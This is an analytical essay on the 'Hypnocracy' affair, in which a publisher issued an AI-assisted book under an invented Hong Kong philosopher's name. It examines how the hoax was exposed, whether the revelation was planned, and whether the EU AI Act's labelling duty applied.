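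This is a good explanation of how "Xun" can still work as a name now that everybody knows no such man exists, but a weaker explanation of the scandal. Cooley attributes the outrage to an attachment to unique human authors, and finds it telling that false authorship disturbs people more than an assault on shared reality does. But people who buy a Nintendo game know that Nintendo is a company, whereas Xun's readers before April 2025 had been given a false birthplace, education and career for him. They would have had grounds for complaint even if Colamedici had written every word without AI.

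The website's term "distributed authorship" conflates how a text was written with whom its author's name refers to. Colamedici may well have shared the writing with ChatGPT and Claude, to an extent that outsiders cannot measure, but the name "Xun" does not refer to any lasting combination of the three. Colamedici told La Nación that Xun is not a bot that gives intelligent answers, and there is no evidence of a separate system called Xun that could write or reply without him. Until April 2025, Xun was therefore Colamedici's pseudonym with a fictional character attached, a description the website rejects.

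## What outsiders found, and whether the exposure was planned

In February 2025, the Italian writer Laura Ruggeri doubted that Xun was who he was supposed to be. The order of his names struck her as odd because Chinese speakers put the surname first, which would make him Xun Jianwei. Her colleagues in Hong Kong had never heard of him.

Neither point proves much. Asian authors who live in Europe often adopt the Western name order, as Byung-Chul Han has, and a man who left Hong Kong to study in Dublin might know few people in the universities there. But Ruggeri was right to ask whether anybody knew Xun. In the same month, Cimatti looked up the people in the book's Berlin experiment but not the book's author. Ruggeri's doubts had little visible effect on the press, and El País was still treating Xun as real on 26 March.

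### Minardi's search for an interview

Sabina Minardi, an editor at L'Espresso, first became suspicious because of the prose. According to RSM's post, which lists her article among its sources, she noticed "linguistic clues" and a phraseology that seemed designed to hypnotise. This is weak evidence, since an author writing about hypnosis might well choose such a style. AntC, a commenter on Language Log, claimed that any AI text longer than a few phrases "smells" of its origin, and asked why the translators had not noticed. AntC reasoned that if they noticed nothing, perhaps Colamedici had written the text himself. It is equally possible that AI text is harder to recognise than AntC believes.

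Minardi's attempt to interview Xun settled the matter. She tried several times but never reached him. La Nación reports that her search led her to the supposed translator, who confessed when she cornered him. RSM's post adds that Colamedici had invented a literary agent, Sarah Horowitz, to deal with journalists and publishers. An agent would explain how Xun could have corresponded with newspapers without ever appearing, but neither Limón nor La Nación mentions Horowitz, so this detail needs better support.

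She had shown that nobody could produce Xun, and Colamedici admitted that he had invented him. The Spanish news agency EFE's summary of her report, *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe*, includes parts of the interview he then gave her. He declined to separate his own contribution from that of the programs, as he later did with La Nación. He said he started from an article in the newspaper Domani by the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who had observed that Trump was catalysing something new that nobody had yet named. He then ran two projects on two AI platforms and joined them.

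### The date of L'Espresso's report

El Cronista dates Minardi's revelation to Friday 4 April 2025. RSM's list of sources dates two pieces on L'Espresso's website, an opinion piece by the magazine's director, Emilio Carelli, to 3 April and Minardi's article to 7 April. The dates are compatible if L'Espresso put Carelli's column online a day before the printed issue and Minardi's article three days after it. EFE supports this reading by placing her report in the weekly's latest issue.

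So the printed report probably appeared on 4 April. The secret may have come out a day earlier, since Carelli's column openly discusses a book "co-created with AI".

### Decrypt's checks

After the story broke, the news site Decrypt made inquiries in Dublin, where Xun had supposedly studied. His vague profile gave the site few details to check, and by then a missing student record could only confirm what Colamedici had already admitted.

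Decrypt's comparison of archived copies of Xun's website was more useful. The copies are dated, and the site's owner cannot quietly rewrite them. The admission that Xun was invented appeared on the site only after L'Espresso's report. Before that, it presented him as a philosopher from Hong Kong, with no hint that he was fictional.

### Deliberate clues

Colamedici replies that the inconsistencies were deliberate clues and that the revelation was "predetermined". The first claim has more evidence than the second.

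Colamedici told L'Espresso that he had scattered crumbs through the book, "like Hansel and Gretel". At least one of these clues certainly predates the exposure. The chapter on the Berlin experiment and its invented author, Hiroshi Tanaka, was already in print when Cimatti discussed it on 28 February. It is very hard to believe that Colamedici wrote that chapter without thinking of Xun. The name of the series, Hrönir, may well be another clue.

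If a hoaxer says afterwards that a mistake was a deliberate clue, nobody can tell whether it was unless he recorded the plan beforehand or the mistake itself points to the hoax. The Tanaka chapter does point to it. The errors in Xun's biography are weaker evidence of a plan, because a vague Dublin degree and a surname in the Western position look like the work of someone filling in a profile quickly.

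Colamedici told L'Espresso that part of the reader's disorientation came from recursion, the way AI-generated text keeps returning to the same concepts. He called this intrinsic to how the programs produce text. If so, he did not plant the repetition as a clue, though he may have noticed it and left it in.

The clues also did not work. Cimatti found the best of them, recognised it as a game, and still believed in Xun.

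### A "predetermined" revelation

Someone can plant clues without planning to confess. Many hoaxers enjoy dropping hints and would happily go on for years. The revelation was planned only if Colamedici had already decided to reveal the truth when Minardi confronted him, and ideally had also decided when or how.

A commenter on Language Log brought up the physicist Alan Sokal, whose hoax is an example of a planned revelation. In 1996 Sokal got a nonsensical article into the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, then exposed it himself in a magazine within weeks, before any reporter had uncovered it.

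Colamedici's case looks different in most respects. Minardi pursued him, he confessed under pressure, and the website changed afterwards. Tlon's page about the affair credits L'Espresso with the revelation and does not mention a plan, although a planned ending would have suited the "narrative performance" it describes. Colamedici also told La Nación that he had never imagined what happened in the previous two months. He was talking about the book's reception, but if he had planned the exposure, he might have mentioned it there.

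The best evidence that Colamedici planned the exposure is the interview with "Xun" in Le Grand Continent, also dated 4 April. The journal later wrote that it had revealed Xun's identity that day, and did not mention L'Espresso. An interview takes time to prepare, so unless Colamedici worked very fast, he must have told the journal something before the printed issue of L'Espresso reached newsstands. But by then he had already spoken to Minardi and knew the exposure was coming. A few days' warning would have been enough for him to offer his own version to the journal, which had printed Xun's essay in good faith. The interview shows that he prepared for the exposure, but not that he had planned one before Minardi called.

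Other evidence could settle this fairly easily:

- a dated email or message in which Colamedici told a colleague when he would reveal the truth
- a contract with a foreign publisher, signed before April, that disclosed how he had made the book
- a draft, from before Minardi's approach, of the epilogue explaining the operation
- a statement from someone outside Tlon whom he had told in advance

Colamedici does not appear to have produced any of these. The French contract is the most promising lead, since the book's unusual origin was reportedly part of its appeal to Philosophie Magazine. If the editors signed in March, then Colamedici was telling some people the truth while Xun still seemed real to everyone else. That would suggest he intended to come clean, but it wouldn't show that he had set a date. The epilogue is less promising, because EFE reports that the book would "now" appear with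 one, which sounds like a decision made after the discovery.

Colamedici probably expected the truth to come out, and he may well have meant to tell it himself. But there is no good evidence that he chose when it did, and the record does not support calling the exposure "predetermined".

### El País and the AI Act

El País removed its article of 26 March and explained why on 7 April. Limón wrote that Colamedici had never disclosed the role of AI and that this violated EU law. El País had asked Colamedici and Tlon for an explanation and received an email promising a reply "as soon as possible". Rosamerón, the Spanish publisher, had not answered.

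The claim that the book violated the EU's AI Act spread quickly. Victor Mair repeated it on Language Log, where one commenter concluded that the deceit was "apparently" illegal in the EU, and RSM's post made the same claim. All of them were wrong about the law as it stood in spring 2025.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its labelling duties, in Article 50, apply from 2 August 2026, more than eighteen months after "Hypnocracy" reached Italian bookshops. The dates Limón gives for the Act are those of the political agreement, 8 December 2023, and the European Parliament's vote, 13 March 2024.

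In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It included extra time for companies whose generative systems were already on the market to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. That duty applies to firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not to Tlon, a publisher in Rome. A change made in 2026 also could not have required Tlon to label anything in January 2025.

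Article 50(4) is the relevant rule on whether a publisher would now have to label such a book. People and companies that use AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose that the text is artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

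| Question under Article 50(4) | "Hypnocracy" |
|---|---|
| Did AI generate or manipulate the text? | At least partly, though nobody outside knows how much |
| Does the text inform the public on matters of public interest? | Arguably, since it is an essay on politics and the media |
| Did a human review or edit it? | Yes, by Colamedici's account |
| Does somebody hold editorial responsibility? | Tlon, whose name is on the book |
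| Did the duty apply on publication? | No |

The exception would probably cover the book. Colamedici says that AI did not write it and that he reworked the text at length, and the more of this is true, the more clearly the exception applies. It does not require an independent reviewer, so it could still apply if a regulator objected that Colamedici had both prompted and reviewed the text and ran the company responsible for it. Nor does it require the author's name to be real, so a publisher could comply with Article 50 and still put an invented philosopher's name on the cover.

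El País could have justified removing the article without the AI Act, because it had attributed ideas to a philosopher who did not exist, a serious error in any newspaper. But removing the whole article was a blunt remedy. It also drew on a ten-country study by the Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford and on the reflections of Cecilia Danesi, both real sources. A prominent correction would have kept that material and left the mistake visible.

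### Whether readers were deceived

Whatever the law required, Tlon deceived readers with a false biography and a false translator's credit, and serious people believed both. Colamedici denies setting up a hoax. He told L'Espresso that he had never wanted to build a forgery to prove that newspapers cannot check information, and that he wanted to create a "narrative ecosystem" in which people could immediately test the concepts they were reading about.

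The denial concerns his motive. He may not have wanted to embarrass journalists, but he did intend people to believe in Xun, because the demonstration depended on it. Readers also could not test anything "immediately", because they did not know they were in an experiment until L'Espresso revealed it. Someone who read the book in February and never saw the news would have learned about Xun's ideas on Trump but not about the experiment.

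In a comment to The New York Times, reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described the affair as performance art, "or simply marketing", using a pen name. The marketing explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets. The tiny first printing supports Colamedici's denial of any particular commercial aim. But L'Espresso reported that the book was reprinted three times in two months and ranked among Italy's twenty best-selling essays. A book by a mysterious young philosopher compared to Baudrillard was also surely easier to sell than another by the co-founder of Tlon.

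Carelli made the most generous case for the book, in the magazine that had exposed it. He asked whether it really matters that AI wrote or co-wrote the book's theses if they are correct, or have at least started an intense debate. He thought the experiment might open a new way of doing philosophy, and that it showed people could have an active relationship with AI and use it to learn to think. His colleague Minardi was less optimistic, seeing proof that AI systems can become co-authors of culture but also a "red alert" for information.

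Carelli is right about the theses. An argument is no worse because a language model helped produce it, and anyone persuaded in March by the book's account of attention and power had the same reasons to accept it in May. Carelli's point applies less well to claims that readers had to take on trust. The book reports the Berlin experiment as a real event and gives no references, so readers who believed that passage were relying on the author's honesty.

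His question also concerns only the use of AI. Colamedici could have worked with ChatGPT and Claude in the same way, put his own name on the cover and explained the method in a preface. Carelli's defence would fully cover that book. The defence does not explain why Colamedici had to invent a philosopher from Hong Kong, the part of the story that Ruggeri had doubted in February.
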